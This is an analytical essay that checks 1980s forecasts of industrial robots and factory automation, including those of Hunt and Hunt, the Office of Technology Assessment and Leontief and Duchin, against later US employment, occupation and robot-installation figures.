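Hunt and Hunt expected slower growth than the industry did, partly because few people knew how to use robots. One company that advertised for a graduate engineer with robot experience got only one applicant who had any, and it was minor. Even the car makers had trouble understanding the machines they already owned.

Another reason was cost. Forecasters who expected cheaper robots to create a mass market were considering less than half the cost of an installation. Tanner and Adolfson priced a single robot for tending a machine at $55,000, but the complete installation at $125,000, because the buyer also needed a gripper, conveyors, controls, guard rails and time to get everything working. Halving the price of the robot would cut the total by only 22 per cent. In a welding system with twelve robots, the robots made up only 34 per cent of the $2.5 million total.

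In *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, a report for the US International Trade Commission, Hogge and Cutchin (1983) found that installing a robot could cost 175 to 500 per cent of its price. More than 90 per cent of the robots going into American factories had to work with equipment that was 10 to 20 years old. The people who had to justify buying a robot were usually industrial engineers, and those whose firms had tried both robots and other automated equipment thought the other equipment did more for productivity.

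Firms also wanted their money back quickly. The Delphi panel said a robot had to pay for itself within two or three years, and expected this requirement to stay the same or become stricter. To repay $125,000 in two years, a robot must save $62,500 a year. If it replaces one person on one shift, that person has to cost the company that much, a very large amount for a machine operator at the time. If it replaces one person on each of two shifts, each has to cost $31,250 a year. These figures leave out repairs, electricity and the months when the robot doesn't work properly, which users repeatedly told Hunt and Hunt would last longer than expected.

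Small firms had the least reason to take the risk. Engelberger himself thought that fewer than three robots at one site were uneconomical because of the maintenance they needed. Three could cost $300,000 to $400,000. Numerically controlled machine tools had met the same resistance. After 25 years on the market, they made up only 3 or 4 per cent of metal-cutting machine tools. In a 1978 survey of small firms that seemed likely buyers, over 72 per cent had never evaluated them. Hunt and Hunt therefore expected robots to remain a technology for large companies, perhaps only the Fortune 500.

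These reasons hold up well. BXA also cited old machinery that was hard to combine with robots, and early American robots that were too complicated and could not deliver the productivity gains buyers expected. It added that American manufacturers had plenty of unskilled labour that cost less than robots, while firms in Japan, Sweden and West Germany were short of workers.

The easy supply of workers probably did more than low pay to limit the use of robots in the United States. Tani found that countries with higher wages generally had more robots, but the United States was an exception. Its manufacturing wage in 1984 was $9.19 an hour, the highest of the eight countries he studied, yet Japan, where the wage was $6.82, had seven times as many robots per worker. The strong dollar inflated the American figure, and the United States would have fitted the pattern at about 124 yen to the dollar,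 close to the 1987 exchange rate. But firms deciding whether to buy robots in 1984 were paying 1984 wages.

### Ten technicians for every robot

The forecasts for robots seem modest compared with the figures in the popular press. Pat Choate wrote that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and a similar number of service workers, would probably lose their existing jobs, many of them in the mid to late 1980s. Ten million was more than half of the American manufacturing workforce. Choate combined the effects of robots and foreign production, and did not say how many of the jobs would go to robots.

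Some forecasts of the jobs robots would create were just as extravagant. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots, which would have meant ten technicians per robot. Newsweek printed an estimate that another 800,000 people would build robots, more than the American motor vehicle industry employed at the time.

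Hunt and Hunt dismissed these figures by comparing them with robot sales, and the figures look even less plausible when Hunt and Hunt's ratios are applied in reverse. At two technicians for every ten robots, 1.5 million technicians could maintain 7.5 million robots. The world had five million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body (*Press Releases*, 2026). At 1.6 robots per worker, 800,000 workers would build nearly 1.3 million robots a year, about twice as many as factories worldwide installed in 2025.

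Such numbers were readily repeated because there were few others to quote. The Newsweek article drew on Cetron and O'Toole and on other forecasters, so a reader could not easily tell who had first calculated the 800,000 figure, or how. The Office of Technology Assessment did include a warning when it reported Business Week's figure of 45 million jobs to Congress.

Secretary of Labor Raymond Donovan told the Productivity Advisory Committee that by 1990 half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists. At the time, white-collar workers of every kind, including clerks, made up 28 per cent of manufacturing employment and 16 per cent of employment in the car industry. Only factories that made robots already fitted Donovan's description, with white-collar workers making up about two-thirds of their staff.

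Hunt and Hunt argued that people tend to blame machines for job losses in a recession and forget about the machines once it ends. They gave an earlier example from the recession of 1961, when Walter Buckingham wrote that 160,000 unemployed people in Detroit would probably never make cars again, partly because of automation. Employment in the car industry reached new peaks within a few years, and its all-time peak in 1978.

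### General Motors' plan

The car industry's own plans seemed much firmer evidence. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and planned to have 5,000 by 1985 and 14,000 by 1990. This would have required growth of 47 per cent a year for a decade, but the company was rich and had already committed to a major refit of its plants. By April 1982 it reported having 1,758 robots, including some it had received but not yet put to work. Hunt and Hunt thought it could easily reach its target of 2,300 for 1983.

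The forecast for General Motors, the country's largest robot buyer, depended in its later years on assembly robots, which had not yet been proven outside the laboratory. In 1980 the company had 138 welding robots and 17 assembly robots. By 1990 it wanted 2,700 for welding and 5,000 for assembly, and it expected to install about three-quarters of the assembly robots after 1985. Nearly two-thirds of all the robots in the plan were due in those last five years.

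It is very unlikely that General Motors reached 14,000 robots. To do so, it had to add 9,000 between 1985 and 1990, more than half of the roughly 17,000 added in the whole country. GMFanuc, a robot company that General Motors owned jointly with the Japanese firm Fanuc, lost $90 million in orders from car makers, who blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash. Its sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported. At $30,000 to $100,000 per system, the lost orders amounted to between 900 and 3,000 robots.

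This also undermined the forecasts for the car industry. Hunt and Hunt gave the car makers a fairly narrow range, 15,000 to 25,000 robots, because the companies had announced their planned purchases. Those announcements were good evidence of what the companies wanted to do, but a company can cancel its plans in one bad year. Tanner and Adolfson's forecasts for North American car plants ranged from 18,500 robots, if business stayed poor, to 35,700, if the government subsidised robots and helped displaced workers. The higher figure is almost as many robots as all American industries had in 1991.

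### What happened to the robot makers

Robot manufacturers had built factories expecting a boom in demand. Hogge and Cutchin counted about 50 American robot makers in 1982, six of which accounted for 80 per cent of shipments. Between 1979 and 1983 the industry raised its capacity from 1,264 robots a year to 6,827, but it used only 48 per cent of that capacity in 1983. The typical firm lost 42 cents for every dollar of sales in 1982 and expected to lose 49 cents in 1983.

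Robot makers remained optimistic, projecting that American production would rise from 3,400 robots in 1984 to 22,000 in 1988, or almost 60 per cent a year. They expected part of the increase to come from cheap educational robots. But they expected the value of their shipments to rise by only 18 per cent in 1983, and they were already losing money on the robots they sold.

Hogge and Cutchin also concluded that American makers had an overall competitive advantage in their home market. They offered better service, training and supplies of spare parts, and imports had only 11 per cent of the market in 1982. But foreign robots were cheaper in five of the eight categories the report compared. By 1989 imports had at least 62.7 per cent of the market, according to BXA. Shipments of American-made robots had fallen by a third in five years, from $225.5 million to less than $150.6 million, and the industry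 as a whole had lost money in four of the five years from 1985 to 1989.

Some companies had invested in the wrong type of robot. Hydraulic robots were the most popular type in 1983, but buyers then switched to electric ones, while one large manufacturer kept working on hydraulics. Westinghouse stopped making robots. Cincinnati Milacron, the largest remaining American maker, announced in February 1991 that it would sell its robot business to the Swiss-based company Asea Brown Boveri. BXA concluded that the United States was "nearly out of the industrial robot business".

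American factories kept buying robots after American robot manufacturing collapsed. Companies in the United States took a record $517.4 million in robot orders in 1990, a third more than in 1985. They could fill those orders with robots made in Japan, and GMFanuc, by then the largest seller in the country, imported most of its machinery. In the third quarter of 1990, customers ordered 1,236 robots, and imports filled more than 80 per cent of the orders, leaving fewer than 250 for American factories to build. Forecasters had generally expected robot sales and robot-building jobs to grow together, but the sales came later than predicted and brought very few of the jobs to the United States.

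### When the forecast levels arrived

The number of robots in use did reach the forecast levels, but years late. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reported that 53,000 were at work in the United States, as estimated by the trade association, by then renamed the Robotic Industries Association. The stock therefore reached the bottom of Hunt and Hunt's range about four years late. After the record sales of 2005, the trade magazine Assembly reported the association's figure of about 158,000, so the level that Engelberger and the Delphi panel had forecast for 1990 arrived roughly fifteen years late. If growth was steady between those two counts, the stock passed 100,000, the top of Hunt and Hunt's range, in about 2001.

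Annual sales took even longer to catch up with the forecasts. Conigliaro had forecast sales of 31,350 robots in 1990, and Engelberger had suggested 40,000. In 2005, the North American industry's best year up to then, manufacturers ordered 18,228. American companies installed 38,000 robots in 2025, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), slightly fewer than Engelberger had suggested for 1990.

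IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) gives the latest count of robots in American factories as 393,700. At two jobs per robot, they would replace a little under 800,000 workers. The ratio is more than forty years old and may be badly wrong for modern machines. But if it is even roughly right, today's robots do the work of fewer people than the one million Ayres and Miller thought the simple robots of 1981 could replace.

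## The Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 report

OTA's 1984 report, *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, is harder to check than Hunt and Hunt's forecasts, whose errors can be measured, because it gives no total for the jobs that automation would eliminate. It forecast when engineers would solve particular technical problems and which occupations would grow or shrink. The report was mostly right about the technology, especially about how long factories would continue to need production workers. It was less accurate about occupations; it was right about machine operators, drafters and clerks, but probably wrong about technicians.

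### Who OTA asked

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) appointed a 24-member advisory panel from universities, the labour movement, companies that sold automation, and manufacturers such as IBM, General Electric and Deere. OTA held separate workshops on the technology, its suppliers and the labour market. The outside reviewers and contributors included Ayres, Miller and both Hunts, forecasters who had already disagreed in print.

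The staff also visited factories, read two or three years of help-wanted advertisements from companies that made or used automation, and drew on 18 case studies. Fourteen of the case studies were about education and training programmes, and the other four were about the work environment. None counted jobs before and after automation. They included some useful examples of its effects on employment, but these could not be added up to a national figure. Several small metalworking firms had won more business with numerically controlled machine tools, because they could deliver faster and prepare better bids, and had hired more people as a result. A large aerospace company, however, expected to need up to a third fewer engineers and related technical staff once it had finished automating.

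For national figures OTA used the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had surveyed employers about the occupations of their workers. The staff chose 1980 as the base year because it came before the worst of the recession and before much of the recent growth in automation. The counts belonged to a set of data that the Bureau had built for projecting employment in 1990, and *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* includes a diagram of the kind of model the Bureau used. The model starts with population and the size of the economy, works out what each industry will produce, and then converts output into workers and workers into occupations. Leaving out changes in working hours, the last steps come to this:

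jobs in an occupation = the sum, over all industries, of (output ÷ output per worker) × the occupation's share of the industry's workers

Suppose an industry sells $10 billion of goods a year and each worker produces $100,000 of them. It needs 100,000 workers, and if 5 per cent are welders, it employs 5,000 welders. New machinery raises output per worker to $125,000 and cuts the welders' share to 4 per cent. The industry now needs 80,000 workers, of whom 3,200 are welders. But if lower prices increase sales by a quarter, it needs 100,000 workers again, and 4,000 welders. A forecast of welders' jobs therefore depends on predictions of sales, output per worker and the welders' share of the workforce, and an error in one can offset or add to an error in another.

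### Why there was no total

OTA's staff did not think anyone could predict productivity and staffing well for factories that were in the middle of automating, partly because companies often changed the product at the same time. Most forecasting models assumed that the product would stay the same. General Electric spent $38 million on an automated dishwasher factory and also redesigned the dishwashers, cutting the number of different parts from 4,000 to 800. A dishwasher with fewer parts needs less assembly whether or not a robot does it. At IBM, a robot bought for other reasons checked the position of pins for wiring, which eliminated most of the later testing of finished assemblies. IBM might then replace the robot, because a new way of bonding wires to boards needed no pins.

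Employers could also organise work around identical machines in different ways. West German researchers compared two flexible manufacturing systems and found that one company had divided the work into three types of job and the other into five. Employers had a similar choice with numerically controlled tools. They could hire a programmer and put a less skilled operator on the machine, or let a skilled machinist do both jobs. With the same tool, a company that chose the first option would report one more programmer and one fewer machinist than a company that chose the second.

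Even the starting figures were in doubt. For 1980, the Bureau counted 197,849 machinists in manufacturing in its survey of employers and 567,000 across all industries in its survey of households. The difference in coverage cannot explain a gap of nearly three to one, because most machinists worked in factories. Presumably many people who called themselves machinists had another title on the payroll. If automation eliminated a fifth of machinists' jobs, the loss would be about 40,000 by the employer count and 113,000 by the household count.

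OTA did not expect automation to cause significant national unemployment in the 1980s or even the 1990s, provided the economy was strong. It expected the labour force to grow more slowly, leaving fewer people looking for work, and the new machines to spread slowly. Numerically controlled tools, for example, made up only 4.7 per cent of metalworking machine tools in 1983, up from 0.5 per cent in 1968. A West German study estimated that flexible manufacturing systems could displace 1,000 to 3,000 people by 1990, less than 1 per cent of the country's metalworkers. But OTA warned that regions with a lot of metalworking would have a harder time.

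The forecast about unemployment was right. The national rate was a little over 5 per cent in 1989 and 4 per cent in 2000. The forecast was less obvious than it may look now, because OTA began the study during a deep recession, when much of the press expected the opposite.

### The technology timetable

OTA's five tables of technical forecasts list 33 problems in computer-aided design, robots, machine tools, flexible manufacturing systems and the complete computer-integrated factory. For each problem, the staff estimated when a laboratory would solve it, when the first company would use the solution commercially, and when the solution would be widely available and require very little custom engineering. The estimates fall into broad periods, from "current (1984)" to "2001 and beyond".

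*Programmable Automation Technologies*, the chapter that contains the tables, describes how the staff compiled them from earlier forecasts and interviews with specialists. They called the dates extremely tentative, especially those for commercial use, which also depended on markets and money. Separating the three stages was a good idea, because many bad forecasts of automation come from watching a laboratory demonstration and assuming that factories will soon be full of the machine. OTA found that almost all industry observers agreed that factories were well behind the technology already on sale. The staff therefore expected companies to spend the rest of the 1980s catching up, with the larger technical advances coming in the 1990s.

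#### Machine vision

A typical vision system in 1984 divided a picture into a grid of 256 by 256 points and recorded each point as black or white. A computer then searched for edges and compared the resulting shape with stored shapes. One system counted paper cups in a stack by finding their rims. Even this required carefully controlled lighting, since a shadow could look like another rim. Some newer systems measured depth by shining a thin line of light across an object and calculating its shape from how the line bent.

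OTA made separate forecasts for three-dimensional vision in "structured" settings, which are arranged to make the task easier, and in complex settings that are not. In a structured setting the camera may only have to detect whether a door is two centimetres to the left of its usual place, while in an unstructured one it may have to find a door that could be facing any direction, behind a pile of other parts and in bad light. OTA's staff did not expect the vision systems of the 1980s to be very general, and thought engineers would depend on clever tricks for many years.

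They were right about this. In 1989 Ayres reported that manufacturers had not yet integrated vision systems with machine tools. In the early 1990s, engineers who tried to use vision to feed parts to machines still found it expensive, slow and unreliable. The Michigan company Perceptron grew from 70 to 300 employees during a project to develop three-dimensional vision, but *Machines that See in 3-D*, a review of the project, lists the need for customised imaging devices as a remaining barrier to widespread use.

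Later systems could guide a robot with a single camera. Smith and Hardin's *Single-Camera 3D Technology* explains that the computer finds several known features of a part in an image and compares the distances between them with those in images of the same part in known positions. It then works out how far the part has moved or turned and sends the correction to the robot. The user first has to calibrate the camera and the robot so that both use the same coordinates, which users complained was difficult. Vision in structured settings had become a commercial product, but it still needed more custom engineering than OTA's definition of "widely and easily available" allowed. Systems for picking loose parts out of a bin became ordinary products only in the 2010s, and robots for cluttered, unfamiliar surroundings came later still.

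#### Flexible systems and common standards

Almost all the flexible manufacturing systems in use in 1984 cut block-shaped parts with mostly flat surfaces, such as engine blocks. OTA gave separate forecasts for cylindrical parts, sheet metal, mechanical assembly and electronics assembly, rather than assuming that a system able to make ten kinds of engine block could soon make anything.

These did turn out to be very different problems. Manufacturers can now buy flexible systems for cylindrical parts and sheet metal, and machines that put components on circuit boards can switch to a different board by loading a new program. People still do much of the mechanical assembly. A circuit board component arrives on a reel, facing the right way, and goes onto a flat surface, whereas a car engine hose is floppy, and someone may have to push it around three other parts to fit it.

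The more ambitious systems were also slow to work as planned. Ayres described a $20 million system at Ingersoll, an American machine tool company, designed to make 25,000 different parts a year, 70 per cent of them one at a time. The company needed two years just to replace 1,300 computer programs and 225 separate files with a single system for managing the business. Ayres doubted that the factory had fully reached its goal even after more than a decade of development.

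OTA considered the lack of common standards one of the main obstacles to a fully integrated factory, which needs machines from different suppliers to exchange instructions and data. In 1984 they often could not. Several specialists OTA interviewed thought engineers might never solve some of the problems in the tables, such as creating a common language for robots. That problem depended on rivalry between suppliers as much as on technology, because a supplier whose customers have learned its language has little reason to make switching easier. Ayres later noted that most robot makers kept their operating systems secret. Factories have since acquired common networks and ways of sharing data, but the big robot makers still have their own programming languages. The specialists deserve a lot of credit for this forecast, which they reached by considering the suppliers' interests.

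#### Factories without production workers

The most ambitious development in the timetable was a factory that could run from day to day with only a few managers, designers and troubleshooters. The Office of Technology Assessment called such factories "only a remote possibility" for at least the next 10 to 15 years, or until 1994 to 1999. Many engineers had been more optimistic. In the early 1970s, a panel of production engineers had expected central computers to be running complete manufacturing plants by 1985.

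A few factories already ran machine tools at night with one person in a control room. Ayres described a Fanuc plant in Japan where the day shift removed most of the things that could go wrong, so the machines could run unattended at night. Workers prepared the tools and the fixtures that held the parts, and they had already run each program many times with someone watching. They also set the machines to cut cautiously and avoided difficult shapes. The machines could not hold tolerances tighter than 0.002 inches.

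Ayres quoted an estimate that, in a typical case, each of the sixth to fifteenth copies of a new part had a 20 per cent chance of being outside its tolerance, and each of the next ten had a 10 per cent chance. A skilled machinist found the cause, often by noticing the colour of the metal chips, the sound of the cutter or the smell of hot oil. Errors in the first 25 copies hardly matter to a company that makes 100,000, but a company that makes 25 at a time has to solve these problems with every order. Batch factories made most metal parts and were supposed to suit programmable automation best, but they were also the hardest to run without people.

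Ayres thought intelligent machine tools were unlikely to replace machinists before computers could beat the best chess players. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and American employers still had about 300,000 machinists in the mid-2020s.

OTA's forecast was right about 1999 and would have been right for much longer. Fanuc later ran parts of its factories for weeks at a time without people, but American manufacturing still employs millions of production workers. The staff also justified their caution well, noting that factories differ too much for one level of automation to suit them all.

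The report was less careful about robot purchases. It said that General Motors' plan for 14,000 robots by 1990 reflected the company's understanding of how and where to use them. The company almost certainly fell far short, and its plan proved to be poor evidence of that understanding. OTA's staff were better at judging what a machine could do than whether a customer's plans were realistic. Some of the report's dates were also safer than they look, because a development forecast for 2001 or later cannot arrive too late to fit the forecast.

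### Which occupations grew and which shrank

OTA expected programmable automation to increase demand for engineers, computer scientists, technicians, and people who install and repair machinery. It expected less demand for drafters, clerks, labourers, operatives and most skilled craft workers, with the least skilled and most routine jobs at greatest risk.

The table compares the 1980 counts with approximate figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for the mid-2020s.

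| Occupation | OTA's forecast | Manufacturing, 1980 | All industries, mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial engineers | More | 71,442 | More than 300,000 |
| Maintenance mechanics and millwrights | More | 278,599 | More than 500,000 |
| Technicians, except drafters | More | 323,429 | About 400,000 |
| Drafters | Fewer | 116,423 | Just under 200,000 |
| Programmers of numerically controlled tools | Fewer | 9,371 | 25,000 to 30,000 |
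| Lathe operators | Fewer | 155,935 | About 20,000 |
| Tool and die makers | Fewer | 158,586 | About 60,000 |
| Assemblers | Fewer | 1,661,150 | Nearly 2 million |

The modern counts include people outside manufacturing, so they overstate growth. A fall is therefore strong evidence that an occupation shrank, but a rise may only mean that the Bureau is counting more employers. The Bureau has also changed its occupational categories several times since 1980. For example, the 1980 figure for technicians includes science technicians, while the modern one covers only engineering technicians.

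#### Machine operators

OTA's forecast for operatives was most accurate for operators of conventional machine tools. In 1980, manufacturers employed about 280,000 people to operate metalworking lathes, drill presses and boring machines. By the mid-2020s there were fewer than 30,000. Over the same period, the number of operators of numerically controlled tools rose from 52,627 to well over 150,000.

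Imports and weak demand could have eliminated many of the old jobs, but they would not have increased the number of people running computer-controlled tools. The figures also fit what engineers knew about the machines. Ayres cited a West German study in which one numerically controlled machining centre replaced two drilling machines, a milling machine and a boring machine. If one person runs each machine, the change reduces the number of operators from four to one.

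The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1983 that American metalworking firms owned over 2.6 million machine tools, while the country had fewer than 5,000 robots. Because OTA studied programmable automation as a whole, it saw a change that it would have missed by studying robots alone.

#### Drafters and clerks

Computer-aided design reduces the time needed to draw a part, and reduces the time needed to revise a drawing even more. But *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* reports that Tupperware hired more drafting staff after it bought a computer system, because the department could produce more. OTA's staff thought the number of drafters would still fall unless companies began to do much more design work, but that the decline would be slow because employers were training their existing drafters to use the new systems.

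The United States had somewhat more than 300,000 drafters across all industries in 1980 and just under 200,000 in the mid-2020s. The number of engineers rose from 1.1 million to about 1.7 million over the same period, so a lack of design work does not explain the fall in drafters. Engineers now do much of the drawing themselves, as OTA suggested they might.

OTA was also right about clerks as a group. Manufacturers employed 2.3 million of them in 1980, or 11.5 per cent of the workforce. By the mid-2020s they employed little more than a million, less than a tenth of a smaller workforce. OTA did less well on specific jobs. It put production clerks, who kept track of materials and work in progress, among the workers most likely to disappear. Yet the modern category that combines them with planners and expediters has more than 300,000 people across all industries. The two categories are too different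 for an exact comparison, but computerised factories evidently still need people to trace late orders.

#### Engineers and repairers

Industrial engineers, who plan how a factory makes things, show the clearest increase of any group in the table. Their number more than quadrupled. The modern figure includes other industries, but most industrial engineers still work in manufacturing. OTA had noticed renewed interest in manufacturing engineering, which American companies and engineering schools had long neglected. It also expected automation to eventually slow the growth of engineering jobs, but the counts show little sign of this for industrial engineers.

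The staff also accepted a much less plausible forecast from a 1979 survey of 6,600 manufacturing engineers, who predicted that engineers and technicians would make up half the workforce in automated plants. Their actual share of the manufacturing workforce as a whole is still well under a tenth.

OTA expected repairers to make up a growing share of manufacturing workers but was unsure how far their number would rise. Automated machinery needs more maintenance, and a breakdown costs more when one faulty machine can stop a whole line. But a small buyer may not need anyone new. When a shoe-machinery company installed its first welding robot, it trained its electrician to repair it. OTA also thought companies might buy insurance against breakdowns instead of employing more mechanics. Its forecast was sensible and is consistent with modern figures.

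#### Technicians, programmers and assemblers

OTA called technicians the new "skilled workers" of the economy. It expected them to take over some work from engineers and some from machinists, because computers would reduce the skill needed for both. Manufacturing had about 323,000 technicians in 1980, excluding drafters. In the mid-2020s, all industries had about 400,000 engineering technicians. If roughly half of them worked in manufacturing, as in 1978, manufacturing had about 200,000. Including science technicians who work in factories would raise this figure, but probably not above the 1980 level.

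Some technicians may have acquired different titles, particularly in computing. But OTA may also have misjudged who would do the work. Software that makes a difficult task easier can let an employer give it to a technician, but it may also let the engineer do it without a technician's help. Engineers seem to have taken on drafting in this way, and may have taken on other technical work too.

The staff also thought that the need for programmers of numerically controlled tools was temporary, because design software would eventually write the machines' instructions and factories would need fewer programmers. The software arrived, but the number of programmers roughly tripled. Each part may well need less programming than it did in 1980, but factories have many more machines to program. The need has lasted forty years, though OTA did warn that such temporary needs could last for many years.

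The number of assemblers has not fallen either, although OTA had described them as potentially "quite vulnerable" in the long run. Across all industries there are now nearly two million, more than in 1980. The all-industry figure is the right one to use because many assemblers now work in factories through temporary employment agencies, which the official figures count as a different industry. In 1980 all but 51 of the country's assemblers worked in manufacturing. Output has grown a great deal since 1980, so automation and better product design may have prevented a much larger increase in the number of assemblers.

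Drivers of forklifts and other industrial trucks did better still. OTA expected automated storage and transport to replace people who moved materials around factories, a group that included 269,105 industrial truck operators in 1980. By the mid-2020s there were nearly 800,000 such operators in all industries, many of them in warehouses. OTA may still have been right about factories, but its forecast covered only manufacturing, so it could not show that drivers who lost factory jobs could look for work in warehouses.

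#### Jobs at the companies that made the machines

OTA expected automation suppliers to create fewer jobs than their customers eliminated, and to offer very few to displaced factory workers. Suppliers mainly needed engineers, programmers and sales staff, and they often imported the machinery. Mergers could reduce even these jobs. After Westinghouse bought Unimation, it decided that the combined robotics workforce was too large.

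This was one of OTA's best forecasts, since American robot makers employed very few people in 1989. The number of industrial software jobs did grow, but most former drill press operators could not realistically move into writing design software.

### How accurate were the Bureau's own numbers?

OTA could have taken the Bureau's projections for 1990 and 1995, adjusted them for automation and published the result. Whether this would have been useful depends on how accurate the projections were.

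The Bureau evaluated its projections for 1990 in 1992 and its projections for 1995 in 1997. Both times, it had correctly predicted the direction of change for most occupations. It was much less accurate about the size of the change, and an error of about a fifth was not unusual for a single occupation. It generally expected occupations to grow or shrink less than they did. Electrical engineers were one of the exceptions. In 1983 the Bureau expected their number to rise by about two-thirds by 1995, but the actual increase was well under half.

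The Bureau also overestimated manufacturing employment. In the mid-1980s it projected that manufacturing would employ about 21 million people in 1995, about 14 per cent more than the actual number of about 18.5 million. Even if the Bureau had known exactly what share of manufacturing workers would be assemblers, it would still have predicted about 14 per cent too many assemblers.

These errors were much larger than the effects that other forecasters expected from robots. Hunt and Hunt, for example, thought robots would replace only 1 to 3 per cent of all assembly jobs by 1990. If a projection can easily be wrong by 20 per cent, subtracting 2 per cent for robots makes it look more precise but no more reliable. OTA's staff did not have the Bureau's later reviews, but these support the staff's decision not to publish a total.

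### Could the forecasts have been wrong?

OTA's caution may have been mere vagueness. It forecast the long-term direction of change for occupations, but not the timing or size. A predicted fall would therefore count as correct whether it turned out to be 1 per cent or 90 per cent, although a training college would respond very differently to the two. OTA also wrote that automation would "depress" the number of manufacturing jobs, while other factors would support manufacturing employment for the rest of the century. That description would have fitted a small rise as well as the small fall that occurred.

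Some directions were also easy to predict. A forecaster who knew nothing about robots could have matched much of OTA's record by extending existing trends. Production workers' share of manufacturing employment had fallen from 70.8 per cent in 1977 to 68.1 per cent in 1980. The number of operatives in the whole economy had not grown since 1972, while the number of people who repaired data-processing machines had risen by 89 per cent.

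OTA deserves more credit where it predicted that a trend would reverse. Clerical employment in manufacturing had been growing for years, and OTA correctly expected it to fall. Machinists are a harder case. According to the household survey, their number rose by 190,000 between 1972 and 1980, but OTA expected a decline. The household survey has since shown a fall, from 567,000 to fewer than 400,000. The employer survey seems to show a rise, from 197,849 in manufacturing to about 300,000 in all industries. The household figures are the better comparison because they cover all industries in both years, so OTA was probably right. Still, it is hard to blame OTA for not predicting the percentage when two official surveys can differ on whether an occupation grew over four decades.

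OTA's directional forecasts were too vague to be much use for planning. They were still specific enough to be proved wrong, as OTA was about tool programmers and seems to have been about technicians. The lack of data was a good reason not to publish a single total, but the staff could still have published ranges, as Hunt and Hunt had done, or said which forecasts they trusted most.

OTA's most useful advice about jobs was that the fewer tasks a job contained, the more likely a machine was to eliminate it. A worker who only did spot welding on a car line was more likely to be replaced than one who also repaired the welding guns. Arc welders in aircraft factories were less likely to be replaced than either, because their work varied more and machines might never do it well enough to replace large numbers of them. A student choosing a welding course in 1984 could have used this rule to avoid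 the most repetitive work without giving up the trade, which employed about as many people forty years later.

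## Economy-wide models of automation and total employment

OTA decided in 1984 not to publish a total for the jobs that automation would eliminate. In the same year, Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin finished a study that gave a total for the effect of computers on the whole economy. They calculated that the country would need 20 million fewer workers in 2000 with computers than without them, if Americans bought the same goods and services in both cases. Some readers mistook this estimate of labour savings for a forecast of mass unemployment.

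### How an input-output model counts jobs

An input-output model tracks purchases between industries, so it can count the steelworkers and accountants who contribute to a car but do not work for a car maker.

Suppose a country has only two industries, goods and services. To produce a dollar's worth of output, each industry uses 20 cents' worth of goods and 30 cents' worth of services. Households and other final buyers want $100 million of each. Total output has to cover those purchases as well as everything the industries use themselves, so x = Ax + y, where *x* is the list of outputs, *A* is the table of inputs per dollar of output and *y* is final demand. Solving for output gives:

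x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number one. For this country, (I − A)⁻¹ works out as follows.

| Output needed | Per $1 of goods for final buyers | Per $1 of services for final buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | $1.40 | $0.40 |
| Services | $0.60 | $1.60 |

The country therefore has to produce $180 million of goods and $220 million of services. The forecaster multiplies each industry's output by its labour coefficient (the number of workers it needs per unit of output) and adds the results to get total employment. If goods need 10 workers per million dollars of output and services need 20, the country needs 1,800 + 4,400 = 6,200 workers.

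Robots now reduce the labour coefficient for goods from 10 to 8. The goods industry then needs 1,440 workers and the country needs 5,840, a saving of 360. A forecaster who looked only at the $100 million of goods sold to final buyers would find a saving of 200. The other 160 are saved in producing goods that the industries use themselves.

The calculation assumes that final buyers still want $100 million of each product, even though goods have become cheaper to make. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, pointed out that Leontief and Duchin's model had the same drawback. Lower costs could not raise demand in their model, because Leontief and Duchin set most of final demand in advance.

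### Four versions of the year 2000

The full model had 89 industries and 53 occupations. Leontief and Duchin took final demand from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of moderate growth, except for investment, which the model calculated from the growth of each industry. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) describes their four scenarios. In Scenario 1, technology stopped improving in 1980. In Scenarios 2 and 3, computers gradually took over more office work and control of machinery, faster in Scenario 3 than in Scenario 2. Scenario 4 had the same technology as Scenario 3 but lower final demand.

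Leontief and Duchin had to estimate how much labour the new machines would save, using research papers, trade publications and their own judgement. They assumed that in 2000 word processing would affect 70 per cent of secretaries and 80 per cent of their time, and would save 80 per cent of that time, or about 45 per cent of all secretarial labour. They assumed that other office equipment would affect 35 per cent of secretaries and 45 per cent of their time, and would save 75 per cent of that time, or about another 12 per cent of the total.

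Adding the two savings leaves 43 per cent of the original labour, close to the 45 per cent the model used for secretaries, typists and stenographers together. But the two kinds of equipment would together affect 125 per cent of a secretary's working day, so adding the savings probably counts some time twice.

The table shows how the number of workers needed in Scenario 3 differs from the number needed in Scenario 1.

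| Workers | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.5% fewer (over 11 million) | 11.7% fewer (over 20 million) |
| Clerical workers | 32.4% fewer | 45% fewer |
| Managers | 13.9% fewer | 41% fewer |
| Professionals | 5.5% more | 21.5% more |

The Office of Technology Assessment warned that "fewer" meant fewer than without further automation, not fewer than in 1978, the base year. Total employment rose by 76 per cent between 1978 and 2000 in Scenario 3, compared with 98 per cent in Scenario 1. Clerical workers' share of the workforce fell from 17.8 to 11.4 per cent, but because the workforce grew so much, their number still rose by about 13 per cent. By the same calculation, the number of managers rose by a third.

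### Jobs that nobody was available to fill

If 20 million workers are 11.7 per cent of the total, Scenario 1 required more than 170 million workers in 2000. The actual American labour force that year was about 143 million, including the unemployed and the government administrators whom the model left out. The economy in Scenario 1 therefore could not have existed, and nobody would have been available to do most of the 20 million jobs counted as lost.

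Even Scenario 3 required more workers than the country was likely to have. Leontief and Duchin therefore reduced final demand in Scenario 4 until there were enough workers to meet it, which took cuts of 4.4 per cent in 1990 and 17.8 per cent in 2000. This scenario shows how far living standards could rise if everyone in the labour force had a job, so it can't predict unemployment.

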